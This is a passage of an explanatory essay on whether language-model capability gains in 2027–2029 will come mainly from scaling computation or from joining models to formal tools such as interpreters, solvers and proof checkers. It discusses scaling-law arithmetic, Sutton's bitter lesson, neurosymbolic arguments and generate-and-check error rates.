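# Scale or formal tools: where the next gains in language-model capability will come from

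## What the question asks

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text by repeatedly adding a likely next piece. Such programs now write software, prove theorems and work through long office tasks. Forecasters disagree about where improvements in the near term, roughly 2027 to 2029, will come from. Some expect them to come from scale, meaning the computation, data and parameters used to train a model and the computation used to run it. Others expect them to come from joining models to ordinary programs with exact rules, such as a calculator or a proof checker. A third group thinks this is a poor division, because models learn to use such programs through training, and training requires computation.

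### How a model is trained and run

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and nobody enters facts or grammar into it by hand. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains in a primer that the function's parameters, the numbers inside it, start out random, and an automatic procedure then adjusts them until the function does better at whatever task the developers have set.

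In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Tokens are the units a model reads and writes, such as a word, a fragment of a word, or sometimes up to three digits of a number. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a pretraining run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Prediction error falls smoothly as developers add computation and data, a regularity known as a scaling law. Skill at particular tasks changes less evenly, and researchers dispute whether the jumps are real or come from how people measure them.

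Developers can also add computation in reinforcement learning, where the model attempts problems and training adjusts its parameters to make rewarded attempts more likely. The reward sometimes comes from people who rate the answers. For mathematics and code, it can come from a checker, which is any procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed answer, such as a set of software tests. Much of the computation goes into generating attempts, most of which may fail.

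The remaining place is inference, when the finished model is run. The parameters no longer change, but a developer can still use more computation on each question by sampling several answers and picking one, or by having the model write out its intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token requires another pass through the network, so a longer chain uses more computation. The model also takes the text it has written as input, so it can use earlier steps in later ones.

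Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from work after pretraining and from computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from bigger training runs. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, without letting them write out any reasoning. It estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model could complete half the time. For GPT-5.5 the estimate was about three minutes. That length had doubled roughly every 373 days, compared with every 182 days in an earlier study of software tasks that allowed written reasoning. Ward and colleagues attribute most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. The size of the gap is rough, because the two studies used different tasks and the uncertainty on the slower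 figure runs from 167 to 691 days. Still, somebody who says "scaling will do it" could mean scaling pretraining, the work after it, or computation at the time of use, and these have not grown at the same rate.

### What sits outside the network

A formal tool is a program that follows exact rules and that a model can call. An interpreter runs the model's code and returns the output. A symbolic solver uses exact methods to search for values that meet stated logical or arithmetic constraints. A proof assistant checks every step of a proof written in its own language, and Lean is the one that mathematicians and AI developers use most. These programs apply the same rules to new inputs as to familiar ones.

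Models can also work with external state, which is information stored outside the model, in files, variables or a database, that the model can read and change. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may say it has booked the ticket, but it has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database.

A model by itself only emits text, so it needs a harness (also called a scaffold) to run code. The harness is ordinary software that gives the model its tools, passes results back and ends the process. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the cycle in the company's coding product. The harness sends the user's request to the model, executes the tool call the model outputs, adds the result to the input, and repeats until the model produces a message for the user. The main product is often a set of files changed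 during the cycle, and the final message is only a notice of those changes.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness and splits the harness into six jobs: what the model observes, what enters its input, how the loop runs, which actions it may take, what the system stores, and how it checks the work. Much of this work doesn't require formal tools. For example, a harness that summarises a long conversation to fit the model's input may help a great deal without any solver or interpreter. Gains from a better harness therefore shouldn't all be credited to formal tools.

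### One multiplication, three ways

Take 483,920,175,266 × 729,105,834,417. The answer is 352,829,023,178,537,814,929,922.

Suppose first that the model has to give the product without writing out any working. It writes the leftmost digit first, which is difficult because long multiplication starts at the right. There, 6 × 7 is 42, so the last digit is 2 and we carry 4. The next column is 6 × 7 + 6 × 1 + 4 = 52, so the digit is 2 again and we carry 5. The third is 2 × 7 + 6 × 1 + 6 × 4 + 5 = 49, which gives a 9. By the twelfth column, the digit depends on 78 of the 144 single-digit products, and the network has to account for all of them in the limited number of layers that each token passes through.

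The typical result is a number of about the right size with some wrong digits. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave small models 16,991 multiplications, none larger than three digits by four, and one model's wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. A 1.1% error here would be nearly four sextillion, but the answer would still look fine at a glance. Larger models make the same kind of error, but start making it on larger numbers. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, told GPT-5.2 to reply with only the integer. It got every product right when both numbers were 126 or less, then gave 10,314 for 127 × 82, which is 10,414. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, score difficulty as total digits times non-zero digits. Accuracy in their tests was often close to zero above a score of 100, and the twelve-digit example scores 528.

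The training method and the layout of a problem can matter more than the size of the network, as two studies of multiplication show. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues report that a two-layer network trained directly on four-digit pairs got under 1% right, as did a twelve-layer one. The two-layer design reached 100% when they trained it on examples with written steps and then removed the steps a few at a time. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to laying digits out in a single line and finds that 321 parameters are enough on a two-dimensional grid. These are toy networks built for one job, so they provide little evidence of how a general model would fare.

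If the model can write out its working, it multiplies the first number by 7 to get 3,387,441,226,862, then by 10 to get 4,839,201,752,660, adds them to get 8,226,642,979,522, and continues through the remaining digits. Each line is easy, but there are many, and a mistake in one spoils everything after it. Balter and colleagues point out that if each elementary operation fails independently with probability p, the chance of a correct answer after N operations is (1 − p)^N. For the 144 digit products alone, a failure rate of one in a thousand gives an 87% chance of success, and one in a hundred gives 24%.

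A model can get the partial products right and still add them incorrectly. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B multiplies 62 by 79, gets both partial products right (558 and 4,340), and adds them to 4,858 instead of 4,898. After further reinforcement learning, the model added them correctly. So this route improves with training, and it has improved quickly. In late 2024, according to AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), GPT-4o had trouble with four-digit multiplication and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had trouble with numbers beyond nine digits. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal test, gave models seven multiplications five times each. Its June 2026 update lists three models that got all 35 answers right, including those for nine digits by nine. A current frontier model may well get the twelve-digit product right on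 paper.

With an interpreter, the model writes one line of Python code, `print(483920175266 * 729105834417)`. The harness runs it and returns 24 digits, which the model copies into its reply. Python's whole numbers have no fixed size limit, so it computes the product exactly. The model may still fail to make the call, mistype a digit in the code, or miscopy one from the result. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) had seven systems add pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long. Only the one that could run code avoided a large fall in accuracy, and its remaining errors came from skipping the tool or miscopying the result.

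Exact rules can still be wrong for the task. The ordinary number type in JavaScript, another programming language, keeps about sixteen significant digits and always rounds off the rest in the same way. In the original May 2025 run of the test by sanand0, JavaScript rounded the answer key for the nine-digit problem, the only one that no model appeared to solve. The update corrects the key, but without a rerun of the older models, nobody can say how much of the apparent progress on that problem is real.

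### From one call to a training run

A calculator call is about the loosest connection a language model can have to a tool, because the model gets back one number and nothing persists. The connection is tighter when an agent works in a loop with files. A coding agent reads a program, edits it, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again, perhaps hundreds of times. The files carry the progress from one step to the next, so a bad edit in step five is still there in step fifty unless something catches it.

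A solver takes over more of the reasoning. Suppose a hospital wants a rota in which nobody works two nights running and every shift has a senior nurse. The model translates those requirements into constraints, and the solver either finds a rota that meets them or proves that none exists, a search that would be too large for a chain of thought. The risk then lies in the translation. If the model leaves out the senior-nurse requirement, the solver can return a rota that meets every constraint it was given but leaves some shifts without a senior nurse.

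The model and the tool are most closely connected when the tool is used in training. A model writes attempted proofs in Lean's language, Lean accepts or rejects each one, and the accepted proofs earn the reward used to update the model's parameters. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains that the harness at training time runs many such loops in parallel and feeds the results back to update the model. The finished model may then reason better even without Lean. It is hard to say whether to credit scale or the tool for that gain, since it depended both on the computation used to generate the attempts and on Lean to select which ones the model learned from. Researchers call all of these arrangements neurosymbolic systems, a term for any combination of a neural network with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, however much each part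 contributes.

### Three separate questions

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. One such question is what makes a finished system better than another today. Hugging Face notes that two products built on the same model can feel completely different to use. Answering this question requires a comparison that changes the harness while keeping the model fixed, or the reverse. Otherwise, a test score measures the model and harness together. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes developers who see a composite score move by a few points and don't know why.

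A part can be necessary to every system without explaining why systems improve from year to year. Python could multiply whole numbers exactly long before language models could call it. If systems that use Python do better this year than last, something else must have changed, perhaps how reliably models call it or what the harness does with the result.

An investor or a laboratory manager would read the question as asking where the next unit of money or effort will gain most. Guo and colleagues give one data point on scale. Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters took about 30.8 million chip-hours to train, against 7 million for the version with 70 billion, and scored 2.6 points higher on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, and 1.7 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. That looks like a poor return, but scores on both tests were already high, and they give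 no matching figure for the same money spent on tools. The answer also depends on who is spending, since a company with a hundred thousand chips has different options from a firm with two programmers.

People often confuse these. A coding agent does badly when it cannot run tests, but it doesn't follow that the next gains will come from better test runners. The agent would do even worse without its model, and neither fact shows which of the two has more room for improvement.

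The answer affects what forecasters should watch. Anyone who expects capability to follow training computation can watch chip orders, data-centre construction and the size of training runs, some of which are visible years ahead. Bengio and colleagues cite forecasts that the computation behind the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030. Anyone who expects the gains to come from tools has to watch new harnesses, libraries of machine-checked mathematics, and programs that translate ordinary problems into a solver's language. They should also be ready for a jump in ability without a new model, possibly from a small team. If each route makes the other more productive, watching only one would be misleading, so a forecaster for 2027 to 2029 would need to follow both and ask which is currently limiting the other.

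## The case that more scale will bring the gains

People who expect the next gains to come from scale point out that, in the past, methods that use a lot of computation have overtaken methods that rely on human insight into the problem. They also note that a language model's prediction error falls with scale along a curve that developers can fit on small models and extend to large ones.

### The bitter lesson

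Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, made the historical argument in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He starts from the falling cost of computation. Researchers usually plan as though their computing power will stay fixed, so the obvious way to improve a program is to write their own knowledge of the subject into it. But within a few years they have far more computation. Sutton sees a recurring pattern in which this built-in knowledge helps at first, then stops helping and even gets in the way. The breakthrough comes from search and learning, which keep improving as computation grows. He concludes that researchers should work on such methods and let the machine discover the content.

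In 1997 a chess program beat Garry Kasparov by deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Twenty years later, a program that combined search with learning from self-play beat the world's top Go player. In speech recognition, statistical methods won an early competition against programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Methods that relied less on built-in human knowledge later prevailed in computer vision too.

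The argument also depends on the next case going like these, but Sutton chose prominent examples and didn't count how often each approach had won. He also grants that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term". A forecast for 2027 to 2029 is fairly short-term, so a reader could accept the essay and still expect tools to supply most of the gains in those years.

It is also unclear whether Sutton's argument counts against formal tools. He objects to researchers building their own knowledge of chess or speech into programs, and a symbolic solver contains very little such knowledge. It works by searching, and Kasparov's computer opponent also searched through moves using explicit rules. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) gives the current example of Stockfish, the best chess program today, which pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree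 of allowable moves.

In the same article, Sutton says that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". He seems to object mainly to the manual crafting. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he groups Lean with Go as settings where planning already works because we know the rules. He thinks the hard problem is planning in a world whose rules the system has to learn.

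Sutton also gives little support to people who want to scale language models. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he says that these models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel replies that developers also expect most future computation to go into learning from experience, and see language models as a starting point. Sutton answers that starting from human knowledge is harmless in principle but has always gone badly in practice, because people get locked into it. The history of chess doesn't show which of them is right about language models.

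*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, published in ICLR Blogposts, argues that the comparison with games is misleading. A chess program can generate new games by itself, but people have to write the text that language models train on, so the models owe their success to the amount of human writing as well as to computation. Reinforcement learning with a checker partly answers this objection, because a model can produce new attempts at mathematics and code much as a Go program produces new games, but it helps less where there is no good checker.

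### Hinton's objection to hybrids

Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, rejects hybrids for a different reason. In an interview in Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), he says that supporters of symbolic AI naively assume that because symbols go in and symbols come out, there must be symbols all the way through. Hinton thinks that large vectors of neural activity lie in between. These are long lists of numbers that together represent many things at once. He compares the builders of hybrids, who still rely on a symbolic reasoner and use a neural network to supply its input, to a car maker who admits that electric motors are good and then uses one to inject petrol into the engine.

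Hinton later told Yascha Mounk that symbolic AI was wrong to start with deliberate logical reasoning. He thinks it works better to solve perception and intuition first, as evolution did in other animals, and let reasoning come next.

The car analogy fits a hybrid in which a network recognises the objects in a picture and a logic program does all the reasoning. It fits a coding agent less well, because there the network decides what to do and the interpreter just runs the code it is given. Hinton's doubts apply more strongly to designs that insert symbolic representations into the network's own processing. Supporters claim that such designs need less training and perform better, but Lappin (2025) finds the evidence "far from clear".

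Scientific American reports that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning. The usual technical reason is that training traces small changes in error back through the network, and a rule that is either satisfied or broken gives no small changes to trace. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem when a formal tool sits outside the network, because training needs only the final reward.

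### What a tenfold rise in computation buys

The quantitative argument rests on a formula from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this curve to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having finite data. The exponents a and b set how quickly those two terms shrink as N and D grow.

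Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original constants were inaccurate because the fitting software had stopped too early and the original paper had rounded the constants too coarsely. They recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the curve, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

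Hoffmann and colleagues tested their results by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, or about 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla. The best way to use more computation is to raise N and D at about the same rate, so ten times the computation means multiplying each by the square root of ten, about 3.16.

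| | Chinchilla | Ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Tokens, D | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| E | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| A/N^a | 0.082 | 0.055 |
| B/D^b | 0.075 | 0.049 |
| Loss, L | 1.974 | 1.921 |

Ten times the computation has cut the loss by 2.7%, which is a third of the loss above E, the only part that any model could remove. Sceptics can accurately cite the first figure and supporters the second. The geometric mean of the probability the model gives the correct next token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%.

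Each further tenfold increase in computation removes about a third of the removable part that is left, so halving that part takes about 49 times the computation. If all of the 125-fold growth by 2030 that Bengio and colleagues cite went into pretraining, it would cut the removable part by nearly 60%.

These figures are uncertain because they depend on which fit is used. With Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, the same tenfold step lowers the loss by 0.067 instead of 0.053. With the constants in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), from a fit to 217 of the runs, it lowers the loss by 0.042. The three fits also give E as 1.69, 1.82 and 1.91, so Chinchilla's removable loss is 0.23, 0.16 or 0.12, a range of nearly a factor of two.

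Extrapolation makes this worse. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for curves that fit at least as well as the one the standard procedure returns. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest run in each set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computation needed to reach the same loss. Some of that spread arises because the standard procedure often misses the best fit. But on an artificial data set, two curves both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed about 75-fold. The curves are nearly flat at that scale, so a small difference in predicted loss corresponds to a large difference in computation. A laboratory can therefore be fairly confident that a bigger run will lower the loss and still have little idea how much computation a given reduction will take.

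### From loss to ability

The formula predicts loss, which doesn't directly measure abilities such as writing a program that runs or a proof that is correct. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale.

Lourie and colleagues rely on a more helpful regularity, which is that models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in size or design. But developers keep changing their data, and post-training can improve a model without lowering its pretraining loss. The case for scale therefore also depends on lower loss continuing to bring the abilities people want, at a useful rate.

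Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* offers a rough guess that ten times the "effective compute" is worth slightly more than one standard deviation of human ability within a profession. One standard deviation would take a median engineer to about the 84th percentile. The guess rests partly on exam results. GPT-4, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, beat it by 1.2 standard deviations on the American law school admission test and by 0.5 on the SAT. The post is speculative by its own account. And because effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computation, the estimate doesn't show what more chips alone would achieve.

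Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide a much larger body of evidence in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They ask what score a developer can hope for after post-training, given the computation spent on pretraining. They gathered scores for about 5,000 existing models and evaluated more than 2,000 others. For each of six tests, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed at a given level of pretraining computation and fitted an S-shaped curve to those scores. They then fitted the curve on models from one period and checked it against models from the next, across four periods ending in March 2025.

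| Test | What it covers | Limit at 10^24 operations | Did the limit hold for later models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied hard reasoning tasks | 70.0% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad academic knowledge | 56.3% | Yes |
| MuSR | Reasoning over long stories | 53.5% | Yes |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 82.8% | Moved somewhat in the earliest comparison |
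| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% | No, it kept rising |

On the four stable tests, the share of later models that beat the old limit stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%. The old limits also mostly held for the models released between April 2024 and March 2026 that Zhang and colleagues evaluated themselves, with mathematics again the main exception. This is good evidence for planning around pretraining computation, with two reservations. The checks between periods covered only amounts of computation that the earlier models had already reached, so they don't show what happens with larger amounts. Also, a crude rule that ignored computation had an average error of 3.6% on later models, against 2.2% for the curve, so knowing the computation helped less than one might expect.

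For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated limit in mathematics rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in the data. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead. Scale can still explain part of the mathematics gain, even though the parameter count didn't change. A model of that size can use 10^24 operations if it trains on about 13 trillion tokens, and Zhang and colleagues found that the mathematics limit rose mainly among models with a lot of pretraining computation. Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the rest, since answers in mathematics are easy to check. The study can't measure how much, because it records only pretraining computation.

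### Which computation counts

The mathematics result is a problem for anyone who uses "scale" to mean only pretraining. Many people who expect gains from scale now also count computation used in reinforcement learning and at inference. Sutton's original argument gives them some support, since it is about search and learning in general and never mentions pretraining. Bengio and colleagues report that more computation at inference brings particularly large gains on complex tasks in mathematics, software and science. The Redwood Research post gives a rough figure for reinforcement learning: OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each beat the one before by about one standard deviation on programming and mathematics contests, and OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much computation as o1.

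The claim that more scale will bring the gains becomes harder to test as it covers more kinds of scaling. In a blog post, Peike Li describes developers moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning, then to search at the time of use, then to many agents working together, and concludes that "there's always another axis to scale". No result could count against that conclusion, because if one kind of scaling stalls, its supporters can name another or say that someone will. Formal tools add to the difficulty because using them can also increase scale. A coding agent that runs its tests fifty times uses more inference computation than one that runs them once, so a supporter of scale can claim the gain as easily as a supporter of tools.

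Patel suggests a reply in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, where he reads the bitter lesson as advice to look for techniques that use computation effectively and at scale, not to spend as much as possible. On this reading, the claim makes predictions that could turn out to be false. Techniques that raise scores by a fixed amount and give nothing more as computation grows should not be the source of lasting progress, and hand-written rules for particular tasks should become less important. The claim would also be in doubt if the largest gains of 2027 to 2029 came from new tools or harnesses while the total computation for training and use stayed constant.

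The reply is good, but it only helps people who say in advance which kind of computation they will add, how much of it, and what gain they expect. Zhang and colleagues came close to doing this with their curves, but the curves failed in mathematics. The claim that there is "always another axis" can't be proved wrong, so it is no use to a forecaster.

### What laboratory leaders expect

Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, which Bengio and colleagues read as a bet that computing power will stay important. The people making that bet may not expect computation to be enough. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and its chief scientist until 2024, has moved away from pure scaling. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects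 another age of research from 2026. He thinks a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but doesn't expect it to transform everything.

Sutton now runs a laboratory too, Oak Lab, which he founded with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning while people use them. In the Sequoia Capital podcast, Javed says the obstacle is "absolutely an algorithmic gap". Their proposed remedies include giving each parameter its own learning speed, so that new lessons don't overwrite old ones. They still want computation, but they think it is currently used in the wrong way. Their long-term goal is a model with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts.

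Laboratories' actions may be more informative than their leaders' statements. In his essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel points out that laboratories train skills such as browser use into models in advance. He takes this as a sign that they expect models to stay poor at learning on the job. He also gives an alternative explanation, that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it again. He accepts this for browsers and terminals but thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to one company, which nobody can train in beforehand.

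All of these people stand to gain or lose money or reputation depending on the answer. A company that has ordered the chips needs scaling to keep bringing gains. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence has raised $3 billion, but it cannot outspend the largest developers, so it would do better if progress depended more on new research than on scale.

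## The case for joining models to formal tools

People who expect formal tools to supply the next gains argue that neural networks and exact programs have opposite weaknesses. A network learns from examples and copes with loose language, but it can fail on cases unlike its training examples. An exact program avoids that problem, but someone has to supply its rules and translate each problem into its formal language. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for thirty years that AI needs both. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he says that a lot of recent improvement probably came from better use of symbolic tools rather than from scaling. If he is right, the companies building enormous data centres have misjudged what drives progress.

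### What Marcus thinks networks lack

In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus named three things that he thinks any intelligent system needs and that neural networks don't provide by themselves.

One is operations over variables. In y = 3x + 2, x can be any number, so the rule works for numbers nobody has tried. Training a network on examples of the rule adjusts its parameters until its outputs fit those examples, and Marcus argues that the network is then reliable only for similar inputs. For example, François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, writes in *Future of AI*, a chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, that a network trained to sort five numbers needs a great deal of data, still makes occasional mistakes, and has to be retrained to sort ten. A few lines of Python can sort a list of any length.

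Marcus also wants structured representations, in which the meaning of a whole follows from its parts and their arrangement. "Horse rides astronaut" and "astronaut rides horse" contain the same words, and a system that relies on which words usually go together may produce the more common scene for both.

Marcus's remaining requirement is a set of records that keeps individuals distinct from kinds. A database has a separate row for each novelist, and if nobody has entered a birthplace, the cell stays empty. A network stores what it learns about one novelist in the same parameters as what it learns about novelists in general, so it may fill in a missing birthplace with a typical one. Marcus warned in 2001 that networks would overgeneralise in this way, and he regards hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up, as the result.

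The arithmetic results described earlier support Marcus's claim that networks apply rules unreliably more than his suggestion that they can't learn them. Some models multiplied successfully by writing out the steps, which shows that a network can learn to apply a rule over a useful range without anyone building variables into it. Without an interpreter, though, accuracy still fell on very long numbers.

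Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, add that networks need a lot of data, don't easily take in expert knowledge, and offer no guarantees. A network assigns a probability to each possible output, and that probability is usually above zero even for outputs that break a rule. The trained network may still break the rule even if the training objective includes it. That is a good reason to keep the rule in a separate program that can reject an output.

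Belle and Marcus also say that anyone who doubts that "scaling is all you need" will find it hard to imagine an alternative to neurosymbolic methods. Sutton and Javed share that doubt, but they are looking for better learning algorithms instead. Belle and Marcus call neurosymbolic methods probably necessary but not sufficient.

### Chollet's search through programs

Chollet thinks people use two kinds of abstraction. We recognise a new beetle because it looks similar to beetles we have seen, and deep learning does this well. We can also notice that two procedures have exactly the same structure and write one general procedure to replace both. He thinks deep learning has almost no ability to do this. He expects AI to get this ability from program synthesis, which means searching automatically for a program that turns given inputs into given outputs, sometimes from only two or three examples.

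The difficulty is the number of possible programs. With 50 possible operations at each step, there are about 312 million five-step programs and nearly 10^17 ten-step programs. Chollet proposes having a network suggest which operations look promising, much as a programmer considers only a few approaches. If the network narrows each step to three operations, only 59,049 ten-step programs remain. But the shortlists have to be reliable, because even if each one has a 90% chance of containing the right operation, the correct ten-step program remains only 35% of the time.

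Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test this kind of reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. He reports that language models grew roughly 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, while scores on the original puzzles rose only from 0% to about 10%. But OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% at about $200 a puzzle and 88% at over $20,000. In a comment quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Chollet describes o3 as a form of "deep learning-guided program search", with the chain of thought as the program. A supporter of scale would describe the same result as a gain from inference compute.

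Some of Chollet's chapter is already out of date. It describes language models as helpless on problems with no direct equivalent in their training data. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the third version of the test in September 2026, using a harness that let it carry forward notes it had chosen to keep. Chollet can reply that he was criticising models that answer without searching, which is consistent with what he said about o3, but then his criticism hardly applies to the systems people now use.

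A smaller experiment gives his programme more direct support. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger built a program search with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in the second version of ARC, for $0.000035 each. They then combined it with the previous year's leading neural entry in the ARC contest. The combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which they report is better than either alone. The scores are low by current standards, but they suggest the two methods solve partly different puzzles.

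### Models propose, checkers decide

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, gives exact programs a more limited role. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that a language model is a good source of ideas, but those ideas aren't guaranteed to be correct, so the model should propose plans and external programs should decide whether to accept them.

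They illustrate this with Blocks World, a standard test in which a plan has to rearrange blocks from one set of stacks into another. The model reads the problem, proposes a sequence of moves, and rewrites the sequence in the format the checker needs. The checker follows the moves one at a time and might find that the fourth lifts a block with another on top of it. The harness adds this criticism to the next prompt, and the model proposes a new plan. The cycle ends when the checker accepts a plan or the allowed number of rounds runs out.

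GPT-4 solved about 35% of 600 Blocks World problems in one attempt. In a related experiment, feedback from a checker raised this to 82% within 15 rounds. If the model had had an independent 35% chance of solving each problem in each round, it would have solved 99.8% of them in 15 rounds, so the remaining problems must have been much harder for it. When Kambhampati and colleagues gave the actions and objects misleading names, GPT-4 solved one of 600 problems, and feedback raised its success rate only to about 10%. The checker worked just as well under the new names, but the model rarely proposed a correct plan.

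Kambhampati wants the checker to be a separate program because models were poor at checking their own work. In an experiment on colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour, GPT-4 was no better at checking answers than at producing them. Asking it to criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) reports that models both accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones. These findings concern models from 2023 and 2024, and later ones may check their own work better. An exact checker would still be needed to guarantee that an answer is correct, as long as models still make some mistakes when checking.

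### The arithmetic of generate and check

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. The chance that 200 attempts all fail is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%, so at least one succeeds about 98% of the time, and a perfect checker will find it. To do as well in a single attempt, the model's success rate would have to rise from 2% to 98%.

About four of the 200 attempts are right, but without a checker nothing shows which ones. Taking the most common answer fails if the model gives the same wrong answer more than four times. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) describes picking out rare correct answers as finding a "needle in the haystack", and reports that voting and a reward model (a network trained to score answers) both did this poorly.

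Now suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also accepts 1% of wrong ones. In 5,000 attempts, the model produces 100 right answers and 4,900 wrong ones. The checker accepts all of the former and 49 of the latter, so 49 out of 149 accepted answers, or about a third, are wrong. In general, if p is the chance that an attempt is right and e is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, the wrong share of accepted answers is

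(1 − p)e / (p + (1 − p)e)

This formula doesn't include the number of attempts. More attempts make it more likely that an answer passes, but they don't make a passing answer more trustworthy.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Accepted answers that are wrong, if the checker passes 1% of wrong answers | The same, if it passes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 50 | 33% | 5% |
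| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 50% |

When right answers are rare, a checker that accepts a tenth as many wrong answers reduces the share of accepted answers that are wrong by about as much as a model that is ten times likelier to be right. This is why supporters of tools think a better checker can substitute for a better model. If neither improves and a developer simply runs more attempts on harder problems, a larger share of the accepted answers will be wrong.

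Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested models on short programming tasks. They had models write many solutions to each task, kept those that passed the task's ordinary tests, and ran those against a much more thorough set of tests. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. One solution wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers but passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers.

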